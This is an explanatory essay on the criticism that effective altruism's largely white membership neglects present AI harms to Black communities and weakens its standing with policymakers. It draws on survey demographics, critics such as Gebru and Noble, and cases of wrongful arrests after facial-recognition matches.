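# Effective Altruism and Race: The Criticism of Its AI-Risk Agenda and Its Standing with Policymakers

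## What is effective altruism, and what is it accused of?

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money or work does the most good, and then tries to act on the answer. It grew out of charitable giving at Oxford in 2009. Today it supplies much of the money and many of the staff for the AI-risk agenda, which consists of research, funding and lobbying aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe or human extinction. Its members are mostly white and male. Critics hold that the movement overlooks the harm AI already does to Black communities and other marginalised groups, and some add that its make-up and manner have made policymakers less willing to listen to it.

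### From malaria nets to AI

The movement's first organisation was Giving What We Can. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it to collect pledges from people willing to give at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities (Forlini, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). The name "effective altruism" came two years later. The seventeen people then setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism chose it democratically on 3 December 2011 (MacAskill, *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, 2019).

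MacAskill defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. The definition doesn't oblige anyone to give or specify a cause. It tentatively takes "good" to mean people's wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. A child in Detroit or Lagos therefore counts exactly as much as a child in Oxford, so a charge of racial neglect, if true, would mean that the movement has failed by its own standard.

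In practice the method comes down to a few questions. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) lists them from a member's point of view: how many people a project helps, whether anyone else is already working on it, whether it would happen anyway, and whether it works when tested. Members also use such questions to rank whole problems, which they call cause prioritisation. Mosquito nets did very well on these questions, because a net costs little, malaria kills many small children, and trials had shown that nets work. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* reports that GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication in 2021 and estimated that this saved more than 36,000 lives. Members applied the same questions to their careers, and some took high-paying jobs to give the money away, which they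 called earning to give.

The worry about AI began outside effective altruism. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to two small research groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first to hasten the arrival of a machine more capable than humans at every cognitive task. By 2005 the institute had turned to the danger that such a machine might do enormous harm, or even kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the other group, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to the whole human species. A subculture of "rationalists" grew around the two groups. They met largely on a blog called LessWrong and prized calculation and a willingness to entertain unwelcome ideas. Many also had ties to transhumanism, which looks forward to a "post-human" future. Critics who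 speak of the movement's circle usually mean these people, many of whom were never effective altruists.

In the early 2010s the two groups began to mix. The argument appealed to people who had just spent years comparing charities, because a machine that might one day escape human control and kill billions was a huge problem that almost nobody was working on. But the argument had no trials behind it like those that had shown that bed nets worked. Campos and Schiff treat this as a central difficulty of the field, because an extinction happens at most once, so grantmakers have no record of failures to learn from and must rely on predictions.

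Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, started an AI-risk programme in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna set up and mainly fund. By 2023 the foundation had made $330 million in grants in the field, by Campos and Schiff's figures, and had become the field's main funder. The grants trained young researchers, ran conferences, paid for fellowships and academic posts, and sustained whole organisations. One grant of $30 million went to OpenAI in 2017, as Scribner notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). Members of the movement also took jobs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic because, according to Forlini, they believed AI could both advance humanity and do great harm, and wanted to work on keeping it under control.

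Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly seemed to be the movement's second major donor. His FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments by June 2022. Then the exchange collapsed, a court convicted him of fraud, and the movement's reputation suffered along with his own.

Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025 and raised its total giving by over 50% that year. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people at $168 million, and describes substantially larger giving since. Global health remains a very large part of what the movement funds, though it has mostly dropped out of the headlines, and the money for AI has not been shifted from Africa. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) records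 $418 million in grants for 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026. Coefficient Giving announced the $1 billion commitment on 23 July. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), a post on the movement's own forum, puts its earlier commitment for the year at $175 million.

### EA, longtermism, AI safety and AI ethics

Newspapers often use "effective altruist", "longtermist" and "AI safety" as if they referred to the same people. These groups only partly overlap, so a criticism of one may not apply to the others.

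Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument for it is that, if humanity survives, far more people will live in the future than are alive now, and their lives count too. This leads many longtermists to worry about existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make its ideology permanent would qualify, even if humanity survived. MacAskill counts climate change as an existential risk only in an extreme form in which farming fails.

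Some people who accept longtermism still criticise the effective altruism movement. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher whom MIT Technology Review calls a longtermist by some definitions, complains that a few funders with one ideology choose which ideas prosper. He also says that legal and economic scholars were writing about duties to future generations in the 1960s, with a focus on the environment. It is also possible to give to malaria charities for life while thinking longtermism is nonsense.

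According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, "AI safety" used to cover practical matters such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. It now usually means studying and governing AI systems to keep them in line with human goals and prevent severe harm, up to extinction. People don't have to be longtermists to care about this, since someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can worry about it on behalf of people alive today. Olvera says that many newcomers join because of AI rather than EA, and that AI safety "is becoming a separate movement". Scribner notes that *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, yet neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, who lead the company, has identified as an effective altruist.

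Some of EA's harsher critics fear advanced AI at least as much as the movement does. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants "humanists" to take over the cause because the movement has grown too close to the companies. The field is still divided over the old OpenAI grant. Some think it sped up the technology it was meant to make safe, while others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. Some people inside the companies are worried too. Stanciuc reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives, the head of its alignment science team publicly agreed.

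AI ethics is a separate tradition with its own people. It centres on the harm that AI systems and their infrastructure already do, and on discrimination and corporate power. Campos and Schiff trace it to computing ethics, robot ethics and the social study of technology, and place its rise between about 2000 and 2020, when researchers took up autonomous weapons, lost jobs and biased algorithms. Government documents on AI strategy also very commonly include large sections on ethics. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to American AI politics, lists AI Safety and AI Ethics as two of six factions.

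The two traditions overlap on several issues, including privacy, misinformation, independent audits and job losses. Some on the ethics side also accept much of the other side's starting point. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously and endorses using evidence to do good, but objects to giving superintelligence outsized attention while highly capable models already need governing. This complaint about priorities is milder than that of critics who condemn the whole project.

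### Four claims in one criticism

Complaints about race and EA are older than the argument over AI. When the movement was known for sending mosquito nets to Africa, critics accused it of white saviourism, with rich Westerners deciding what poor Black people needed. Once AI became prominent, the complaint partly reversed, and critics accused the same kind of people of overlooking Black communities altogether.

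The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when the leaders of all the major AI companies called for a slowdown and federal legislation, and Trump administration officials responded by attacking effective altruism by name (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). That same week, *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day* (Mollenkamp and Amistoso, 2026) contrasted the debate about extinction with the data centres that many Black and Brown communities already experience as an environmental threat. The AI-risk agenda was therefore criticised both for inventing a danger and for distracting from real ones.

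"EA has a race problem" can mean at least four things, each of which needs its own evidence. People who argue about it often switch between these meanings.

One criticism of effective altruism is that too few of its members are Black. In the 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 75% of respondents were white. Whether the Black share is too small depends on the comparison. A small share looks very low against the population of the United States, or against the African families who receive the bed nets. If it matched the share in the universities and technology firms where the movement recruits, the criticism would be weaker, or those institutions would at least share the blame. The wider AI field has the same problem. The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint's *Responsible AI Development Requires a Seat at the Table for Black America* (2026) is about who shapes AI in general, not EA in particular. A survey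 of members is also weak evidence of who approves the grants, since the movement could diversify its conferences while the same few people stayed in charge of the money.

Critics of the movement's agenda say it puts the wrong harms first. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has called it "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence. To support this criticism, critics must show that present harms are real and fall heavily on Black people, but that is not enough, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill Black people too. They must also show that the movement overrates the chance of catastrophe or its own power to prevent it, or that its warnings take attention and money from present harms. Good evidence that the danger is likely and that the movement's work reduces it would count against the criticism.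 So would signs that legislators who worry about extinction also do more about biased algorithms. The movement's malaria grants are evidence against the cruder accusation that effective altruists do not care about Black lives, but they don't show whether the movement has judged AI correctly.

The **conduct** claim is that the movement tolerates racism in its circle. Graham (2020), in *How Racism in Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism Hinders Our Mission*, made a charge of this kind about animal welfare years before the present quarrel. Gebru, in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, says her main interest was the "eugenics angle" of the push for human-level machines, eugenics being the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. The relevant evidence is what influential people wrote or said and, above all, what organisations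 did once they knew. A funder who keeps paying a writer after reading their ugly comment is much stronger evidence than an ugly comment from a stranger on an open forum. Prompt and public sanctions would count against the claim, especially if the movement lost a valued colleague as a result. Proximity is weak evidence. Another speaker in the Truthdig conversation recalls that Bostrom's institute long shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which shows that the two were close but not what either would tolerate.

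The last claim is that all this damages the movement's credibility with policymakers. The most suggestive quotation comes from Senator Cory Booker, a Black Democrat from New Jersey. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, he says that the technology world does not often select for "diversity of America", and that existential dangers concern him but AI is already sorting people's résumés. He does not say that he discounted a warning because a white man delivered it. Evidence for the claim would be legislators who turned away for that reason, or experiments in which the same message persuades less when the messenger changes. Success in Washington would count against the claim, and Politico describes a movement whose money had bought it significant leverage there. Hostility from policymakers would not be enough to prove the claim, because it can have other causes. The Trump administration's stated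 complaint, for example, is that safety rules would let China win, which is unrelated to the movement's racial makeup.

None of the four claims implies any of the others. Suppose a city can afford only one repair. An all-white panel reads the hospital records, finds that lead pipes in a Black neighbourhood are poisoning more children than anything else in town, and correctly puts the pipes first. A panel that mirrors the city's population trusts a faulty inspection report and spends the money on a bridge that was sound. Either panel might include a bigot, and the council might listen to whichever panel it liked better, even if that panel had ranked the harms wrongly.

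Two claims can be logically independent and still describe a cause and its effect. If the white panel had relied on complaints from its own friends and neighbours, it would probably never have heard about the pipes, and a single member from that neighbourhood could have corrected this. The serious version of the argument that the movement's composition shapes its agenda is an empirical claim of this kind. Anyone who makes it should be able to name a harm that the movement missed and give some reason to think that Black colleagues would have caught it.

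## How white is the movement, and how good are the figures?

Nearly every claim about effective altruists' demographics comes from the EA Survey, a voluntary questionnaire that the research group Rethink Priorities now runs about every two years. In the 2024 survey, 75% of respondents who gave their race were White, 10.3% were Asian and 4.9% had two or more racial identities. Men made up 68.8% of those who gave a gender, and women 26.3%.

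The Black share is harder to determine, though it matters most to the argument about race and AI. The 2024 tables put everyone who isn't White into one category, and the written results name only the three largest groups. Respondents who identified only as Black therefore can't have outnumbered the 4.9% with several identities, and they shared the last tenth of the sample with Hispanic respondents and some smaller groups. Earlier surveys report the Black share separately. Gertsch and Barnett's *EA Survey 2017 Series* found that 0.7% of those who gave their race were Black, or seven or eight people. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* reports 0.84%, or 22 people out of 2,607. At the movement's main conferences in 2022, the figure was 2%. One or two in a hundred is a fair guess for the movement as a whole, but it is based on only a few dozen people.

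No newer full survey seems to be out. Rethink Priorities didn't mention one in its August entry in Valerie's *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026), where it advertised jobs, a webinar and a report on wild animal welfare.

### Who answers the survey

Rethink Priorities can't draw a random sample because nobody has a list of effective altruists. Its call for respondents, *Please take the EA Survey 2024*, invited anyone who broadly identified with the movement or was engaged with it "however loosely", and encouraged readers to share a link. It offered one randomly chosen respondent $1,000 to give to charity. The survey had 2,078 respondents. About 29% came from an email sent to them directly, 18.5% from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 14.6% from Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists.

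These channels affect the result. White respondents were more likely than others to say that Astral Codex Ten had helped bring them into the movement (26.4% against 17.2%), while the others more often credited 80,000 Hours (65% against 58.4%). If the blog hadn't linked to the survey, the sample would probably have been a little less white. Rethink Priorities also suspects that people on the fringes of the movement respond less often than core members, but it can't correct for this because nobody knows the movement's true composition.

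The race question also has problems. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) reports that respondents could tick several categories or describe themselves, and that the categories follow the American and British censuses. A Brazilian or a Moroccan may not fit any of them well.

About one in ten respondents in 2024 has no race recorded in the results. The White share would rise to 78% if all of them were White and fall to 67% if none were, so most respondents are White either way. The missing answers matter much more for the count of Black respondents, which twenty or thirty extra people could double. The gap was much larger in 2017, when Gertsch and Barnett had a race for 1,069 people and none for another 621. Of those 621, 554 had filled in a shorter form about donations, which didn't include the question. That explains most of the missing answers, which had led some readers to wonder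 whether members were refusing on principle.

### Has the movement become less white?

The survey began in 2014, but comparable figures on race start in 2017. The table compares the series that Rethink Priorities compiled alongside the 2024 results with the figures that it and its predecessor first published for each year.

| Year | White, 2024 series | White, as first reported | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
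| 2014 | – | – | 75.9% |
| 2015 | – | – | 73.8% |
| 2017 | 88.5% | 88.9% | 71.8% |
| 2018 | 83.4% | 78.3% | 67.9% |
| 2019 | 80.5% | 87% | 70.2% |
| 2020 | 81.5% | 83% or 75.9% | 70.5% |
| 2022 | 78.0% | 76.3% | 66.2% |
| 2024 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 68.8% |

The two columns on race differ by up to seven points for the same year, apparently mostly because analysts handled multiple and missing answers differently. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, about 83% of respondents ticked "White", but only 75.9% ticked nothing else. *EA Survey 2019 Series* (Dullaghan, 2019) reported 87%, which includes people who also ticked another option. The original 2018 percentages add up to only about 90, so the total must include people who skipped the question.

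The 2024 series is the best guide to the trend, because Rethink Priorities compiled it for comparison. It shows a fairly steady decline in the White share. The steepest drop starts from 2017, which Sleegers and Moss regard as an odd year whose data are often anomalous, but the share still falls by about eight points from 2018 to 2024. Men's share has barely moved over the same period. A critic could instead compare the 78% first reported for 2018 with the 75% of 2024 and say that almost nothing has changed, while a defender could start from Dullaghan's 87% and claim a fall of twelve points in five years.

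The non-White share of respondents grew between 2022 and 2024, even though the number of non-White respondents fell. The total number of respondents dropped by about 40%, with a 43% drop among White respondents and a 33% drop among everyone else. A falling White share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more people of other races are joining.

Newer members are also less likely to be White than older ones. This could reflect better recruitment, but it could equally mean that non-White members leave faster, which would make older cohorts whiter even if the racial mix of new members stayed the same every year. Sleegers and Moss checked for this by following each year's joiners through successive surveys. If non-White members were leaving faster, the White share of people who joined in, say, 2016 should rise from one survey to the next. They found no consistent pattern of that kind. This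 is mildly good news for the movement, and it suggests that the imbalance has more to do with who joins than with who stays. But Asian respondents are the largest non-White group, so a few dozen Black members could be leaving quickly without showing up in these figures.

### Compared with whom?

In 2024 about 34% of the survey's respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain, 32% elsewhere in Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. The 75% figure is therefore an average across European groups that are overwhelmingly White and more mixed groups in cities such as London, Toronto and New York. A group that is 75% White would be unremarkable in Germany, but it would be whiter than the United States as a whole and far whiter than the world. Poor and middle-income countries supplied about 7% of respondents, and roughly half of those lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. Although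 the movement has spent much of its money on African children, only 3–4% of respondents came from all the other poorer countries combined, including nearly all of Africa.

The dispute over AI policy is mostly American, so it is more useful to compare the Black share of the movement's US members with the Black share of US adults. The written results don't give a Black share for US respondents. As an illustration, if 2% of them were Black, compared with roughly 12% of US adults, the Black share of the movement in the US would be about a sixth of the national share.

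Suppose Black members were half as likely as others to fill in the survey. Correcting for this would mean counting each Black respondent twice, which would turn 20 out of 1,000 into 40 out of 1,020, or 3.9%, and raise the ratio from a sixth to about a third. To close the gap completely, Black members would have to be nearly seven times less likely to respond than everyone else, which is very hard to believe. Chance also makes the figure uncertain. The 2024 round had about 715 respondents in the United States, so 2% would be 14 people, and a true figure anywhere from about 1% to 3% could easily have produced that count.

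The assumption that Black members respond half as often has some support from evidence of a gap of roughly that size among non-White members in general. *Racial and gender demographics at EA Global in 2022* (Labenz, Li and Nathan, 2023) reports that 33% of attendees at the movement's main conferences were people of colour, while only 22% of respondents to the 2022 survey were anything other than White. If the conferences matched the movement's actual makeup, non-White members would have been a bit under 60% as likely as White ones to take the survey. The match is probably imperfect, because the conference figure includes White Hispanic people, a contractor sorted free-text answers into categories by hand, and people who get into a selective event aren't a random sample of members. Still, the survey probably makes the movement look somewhat whiter than it is.

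The conference figures also show why "people of colour" is the wrong category for this argument. Asian attendees made up 24% of the total and Black attendees 2%, so an organiser could truthfully report that a third of attendees were non-White even though very few were Black. Some readers objected that the label hid this difference. Li replied that the events team knew about the problem, but that finer categories would have been less accurate and the groups very small.

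Even a perfect count wouldn't show at what stage Black people are lost. Suppose, again only for illustration, that they are 6% of the graduates from whom the movement recruits in the United States. The ratio of one sixth then combines two losses. The first, from 12% to 6%, removes half of the expected Black presence before recruitment begins. The second, from 6% to 2%, removes two thirds of what remains, and criticism of the movement's own recruiting applies only to this loss. Correcting for unanswered surveys reduces the second loss to about one third.

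The right comparison pool depends on the job. An AI-safety laboratory hires people with computer science degrees or papers in machine learning, a grantmaker competes with other foundations for staff, and a policy group wants people who have worked in Congress. Matching the racial makeup of those pools would do little to answer the charge that the movement overlooks things, since an AI-safety group with the same makeup as a computer science department can overlook the same things.

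Animal Charity Evaluators surveys its employees on race and other characteristics to check whether its hiring is inclusive enough, according to its *2024 Staff Diversity Survey Results*. Similar surveys at Coefficient Giving and the larger AI-safety organisations would cover the people who shape the AI agenda.

### Why so few Black members?

People in and around the movement usually attribute its whiteness to some mixture of elite universities, personal networks, the cost of starting out and an unwelcoming culture. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

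Recruitment at elite universities is the best-supported explanation for the movement's racial makeup. Almost 30% of the 2024 respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25, and Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard were the most common. Rethink Priorities attributes this at least partly to heavier outreach there. Recruiting at such universities draws on students already selected by schooling, money and admissions decisions. In the 2020 survey, only 11.5% of respondents living in the United States were the first generation of their family to go to university. In 2011–12, 33% of all American students had parents who hadn't attended college. The comparison is rough, since the national share had been falling and some respondents had studied abroad, but the difference is large.

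The racial differences that Rethink Priorities found in how people came to effective altruism were in channels other than personal contact. Non-White respondents were more likely than White ones to have first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours (22.4% against 13.4%) or a local or university group (11.6% against 7.5%), and about twice as likely to credit its online courses with getting them involved. White respondents more often came through podcasts (8.6% against 2.9%), about half of them through Sam Harris's *Making Sense*. Anyone looking for career advice can come across a careers website, whereas a philosophy podcast mostly reaches people who already like philosophy. Personal networks sound just as plausible an explanation for the movement's racial makeup, because people's friends tend to resemble them. Personal contact is the most common way people first hear of effective altruism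 (17.9% in 2024), and 61% of highly engaged respondents said it had helped them get involved, against 27% of the less engaged. But if the racial differences between channels held for Black recruits too, advertising open courses would do more to recruit them than asking members to bring friends.

The argument from money is that the movement's advice is riskier for people with less wealth. Following it often means leaving a normal career, pledging a tenth of one's income, or spending months on a project before anyone pays for it. Someone with savings or well-off parents loses little if this fails. Black families in the United States have much less wealth on average, so the same advice is riskier for a typical Black graduate. The survey can hardly test this argument. In 2020 Rethink Priorities asked how often worries about money or work had troubled respondents' families when they were children,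 and only a small minority answered "often" or "always". But the question was written for that survey, so there were no answers from a wider population to compare these with. One result from 2024 fits the argument loosely. Non-White respondents were more likely to be building skills for later (34.5% against 23.5%) and less likely to rely mainly on giving money (17.6% against 29.5%). This could be because they had less to give, but one would expect the same pattern if they were simply younger or newer to the movement.

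Culture is the hardest explanation to measure, because the people it drove away aren't there to be surveyed. Attendees at the 2022 conferences rated how welcome they felt at 4.51 out of 5. Labenz and colleagues found no significant difference by race, but acknowledged that people who had felt unwelcome might not have come back. Dawn Drescher pointed out another weakness in such scores. She had once given a conference full marks because nobody had been mean to her, but later decided it deserved about a three, after strangers at a cryptocurrency event invited her to their tables and drew her into conversation.

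When Rethink Priorities compared racial groups' satisfaction with the community, it had only 34 Black respondents. An unusually large share of them were dissatisfied or very satisfied, but in a sample that small the pattern could easily be chance. In *Discrimination in AI safety*, Lorenz (2026) and two colleagues, who work in AI safety and the wider EA community, have begun to gather first-hand reports. They say they have heard numerous accounts of organisations mishandling harassment or having no working way to report it, and they want funders, including Coefficient Giving, to require minimum standards of their grantees. Such reports can establish that particular failures happened, but not how common they are or whether they, or racist incidents, help explain why so few members are Black.

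One reader of Sleegers and Moss's results argued that a lopsided group may stay lopsided long after the original cause has gone, even without discrimination, because many people like to be in places where a decent fraction of the others resemble them. Another noticed that only 2.9% of respondents were right-leaning and asked why members didn't treat that as evidence of discrimination, as they might with race. Someone replying from Rethink Priorities' side suggested testing the possible causes. About twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of effective altruism, so part of the political skew might come from exposure, and researchers could show people different descriptions of the movement to see which ones put them off. They recommended the same experiments for race, to separate Black Americans who have never heard of effective altruism from those who have and didn't care for it,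 because the two groups would call for very different remedies.

### Attempts to change it

The best-documented diversity effort concerns conference speakers. Since 2018 the organisers have kept a spreadsheet of speakers' race and gender, and they approach people from underrepresented groups before sending other invitations. People of colour were 13% of speakers in London in 2018, 25% in San Francisco in 2019 and 30% in London later that year. The share has stayed between 25% and 30% since. The increase came soon after the tracking began, so the tracking may well have helped, but these older counts are rough and there is no comparison group. The figures combine all people of colour, so they don't show whether the number of Black speakers rose.

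Conference admissions point the other way. People of colour were 38% of applicants in 2022 but 33% of attendees, so they were about four fifths as likely as other applicants to attend. Labenz and colleagues' best guess was that applicants of colour were newer to the movement and so had less to put in their applications. Reviewers didn't see applicants' ethnicity, but they did see their names and countries of residence. Travel costs may also have kept some accepted applicants from attending.

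The organisers have held meetups for people of colour for years, and attendees often call them a highlight. Another conference meetup led to Magnify Mentoring. Regional conferences have done much more to change who attends. About 80% of attendees in Singapore were people of colour, and most attendees in India were Asian. People who attend regional conferences often go on to the main ones, so the makeup of those could slowly change too, although the organisers expected less of this in 2023 because they had less money for travel grants. None of these programmes has a before-and-after measure of Black membership.

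Community-building in Africa could change the worldwide figures fastest, because the survey has so few respondents there. If the Black share is about 2%, some forty new respondents would double it, and one group in Lagos could supply them by asking its members to fill in the survey. Rethink Priorities warns that local organisers can shift a city's numbers in this way. African members might well correct mistakes in the movement's health and development work, but they would do little to answer the complaint that Black Americans are absent from its AI policy work in Washington. Someone who grew up in Lagos is no more likely than someone from Oxford to know how police in Detroit use facial recognition.

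## What do critics say the AI-risk agenda overlooks?

Timnit Gebru's case against effective altruism grew out of an argument about language models. These systems, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. In 2020 Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI group. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), she and six colleagues warned in a paper that models trained on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia would absorb racist views and amplify them. Google told its employees to take their names off the paper. Gebru set conditions for doing so, and within days she no longer worked there. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. In the paper, she and her colleagues also asked what the field would lose by putting all its money into ever larger models. She was still raising that question when Democracy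 Now!'s *2026 Right Livelihood Awards Announced in Stockholm* (2026) quoted her on it.

### Gebru's argument

Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, partly blames effective altruists for that choice, describing them as an overwhelmingly white and male group with "alarming levels of influence". She argues that their ideology drives the AI research agenda and has created a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. If she is right, the movement helped to produce the biased models and polluting data centres that critics accuse it of ignoring.

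To prove this, she would have to show that the companies would have moved more slowly without the movement. The movement's old grant to OpenAI and its early ties to Anthropic are some evidence. But Google published the design behind nearly all of today's language models in 2017, and had plenty of commercial reasons to build on it. The movement probably sped the companies up somewhat, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

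By November 2026, Timnit Gebru was talking mainly about the field's rich backers. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she names Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, and says billionaires worry about the end of the world because they are too privileged to imagine anything else attacking them. She recalls asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and him replying that it wouldn't kill every human, but AI could. She interprets such warnings as a coded message that there will be a utopia if the "good guys" control the machine and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

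That describes the AI companies fairly well but fits people who want nobody to build the technology poorly. Several of the companies justify building dangerous technology by saying someone worse would otherwise build it first. Of the three men, only Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on existential risk, is close to the movement's AI work. Gebru also suspects that the companies played up the danger with stock-market listings and defence contracts in mind, and were now using it as an excuse not to list. But Anthropic listed two weeks later, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

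In her October interview, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic market faulty products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobby to police themselves so they can avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, notes that President Trump and leading executives had signed a set of voluntary safety standards two days earlier, as her theory would predict. The theory works less well for effective altruists, because in 2024 groups close to the movement backed SB 1047, a California safety bill with binding rules, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

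Other AI ethics researchers make the point about privilege more directly. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's ethics team, told Rolling Stone India that "doomers" tend to be wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, and so think the biggest problem is whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes a similar argument from Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. She says that waiting for a threat that includes the most privileged person in the world implies that threats to Black people, women, disabled people and low-wage workers don't matter until then.

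This argument explains why people hold a belief but doesn't show that the belief is false. For example, people who have never gone hungry can still be right about the danger from an asteroid. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to warn about the technology, told Rolling Stone India that machines replacing humans would be a more serious threat to humanity than discrimination, but that discrimination is happening now and "need[s] to be confronted urgently". Chowdhury's argument works better for present harms, since people learn about many of them from experience.

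Some effective altruists would like to work with these critics. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the movement's forum, describes them as natural allies and calls Gebru's dismissal from Google unfair. It also quotes a tweet in which she called longtermism and effective altruism "bullshit". Part of her hostility comes from a separate argument that the push for human-level machines has roots in eugenics.

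### Noble and the Black press

Safiya Noble, who studies the internet at UCLA, shares many of these worries but came to them differently. Years ago she searched Google for "Black girls" while looking for activities for her daughter and nieces, and the results were full of racist pornography. Her book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) grew out of that search. In *The Questions For AI*, an interview with Wakelee-Lynch, she says chatbots are worse than search engines in one respect, because a search engine at least shows a ranked list, while a chatbot gives a single fluent answer that sounds like the best of human knowledge. She says people get good answers to easy questions and then trust the machine with hard ones.

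Noble also explains how a system can discriminate without using race. Before 2008, lenders used statistical models to find customers for subprime mortgages. The models could single out Black borrowers indirectly, because postcodes and household wealth already reflected decades of redlining, the practice of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods. She criticises the companies and the culture around them. In the Clayman Institute's *Gender, Power, and AI*, she objects to Silicon Valley's stories about great men of science and to the mining of minerals in places such as the Congo. Introducing a September 2026 episode with her, Harriot (2026), in *Is A.I. Going to Murder Us?*, asks whether AI is a bigger threat than capitalism, white supremacy or authoritarianism, and suggests that, according to Noble, "we might not have to choose".

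In the Black press, the big issue of autumn 2026 was data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Mollenkamp and Amistoso quote Representative Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat, who wants the companies creating the new demand for electricity, not people struggling with their bills, to pay for it. Anthony Karefa Rogers-Wright, writing for Black Agenda Report in 2026, is much angrier. In *The r(AI)cial Divide of Big Tech and Data Center Buildout*, he describes Black communities as energy "sacrifice zones" and blames technology companies, politicians of both parties and mainstream environmental groups. A Black Press USA article carried by The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint was more concerned with who gets a say in AI's development.

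An earlier paper for the Congressional Black Caucus comes closer to criticising the AI-risk agenda. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Impact on Black Americans* (2024), its co-author Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist, says that Congress had mostly discussed national security, whereas "AI affects people now". Rohini Kosoglu, a policy fellow who worked on the paper with him, wants "safety" to cover both the model itself and the different risks its users face. An effective altruist could accept both points and still give priority to preventing extinction.

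Some Black writers don't see AI mainly as a threat. Harper (2026), in *AI will worsen racial disparities it didn’t create*, says that blaming the technology may hide the fact that people wrote the code and chose the data. He is at least as worried that Black students will be the last to get access to AI, as they were with laptops and fast internet. The Seattle Medium supports demands for environmental justice but warns readers not to confuse "resistance with strategy". If these writers are right, slowing AI down could also worsen racial disparities.

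Gebru criticises effective altruism by name, but Noble and the Black press mostly criticise companies and officials. An article about turbines in Memphis therefore counts against effective altruists only if the movement could have done something useful about the turbines. Judging this first requires establishing how bad the harms are.

### Wrongful arrests

Facial recognition has produced some of the clearest injustices. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after a false match. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for 11 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

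In a typical case, police use facial recognition software to search a database with a photo of the suspect, and get back a list of similar faces. An innocent person on that list may look a lot like the culprit, because the software was searching for lookalikes. If officers then put that person in a photo line-up, a witness may well pick them out. The witness is responding to the same resemblance the software found, so the identification only seems to confirm the match.

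*The Washington Post*'s investigation *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans, nearly all of them Black, after facial recognition matches. Officers had often skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi. Later that year *The New York Times* reported that Trevis Williams, a Black man, had spent more than two days in jail in New York although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

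Three of the *Post*'s eight cases came from Detroit, where about 78% of residents are Black. Three Detroit residents chosen at random would all be Black nearly half the time (0.78³ ≈ 0.47), so those cases alone are weak evidence of racial bias. But most of the others happened in places with much smaller Black populations, which makes chance a poor explanation for the whole list.

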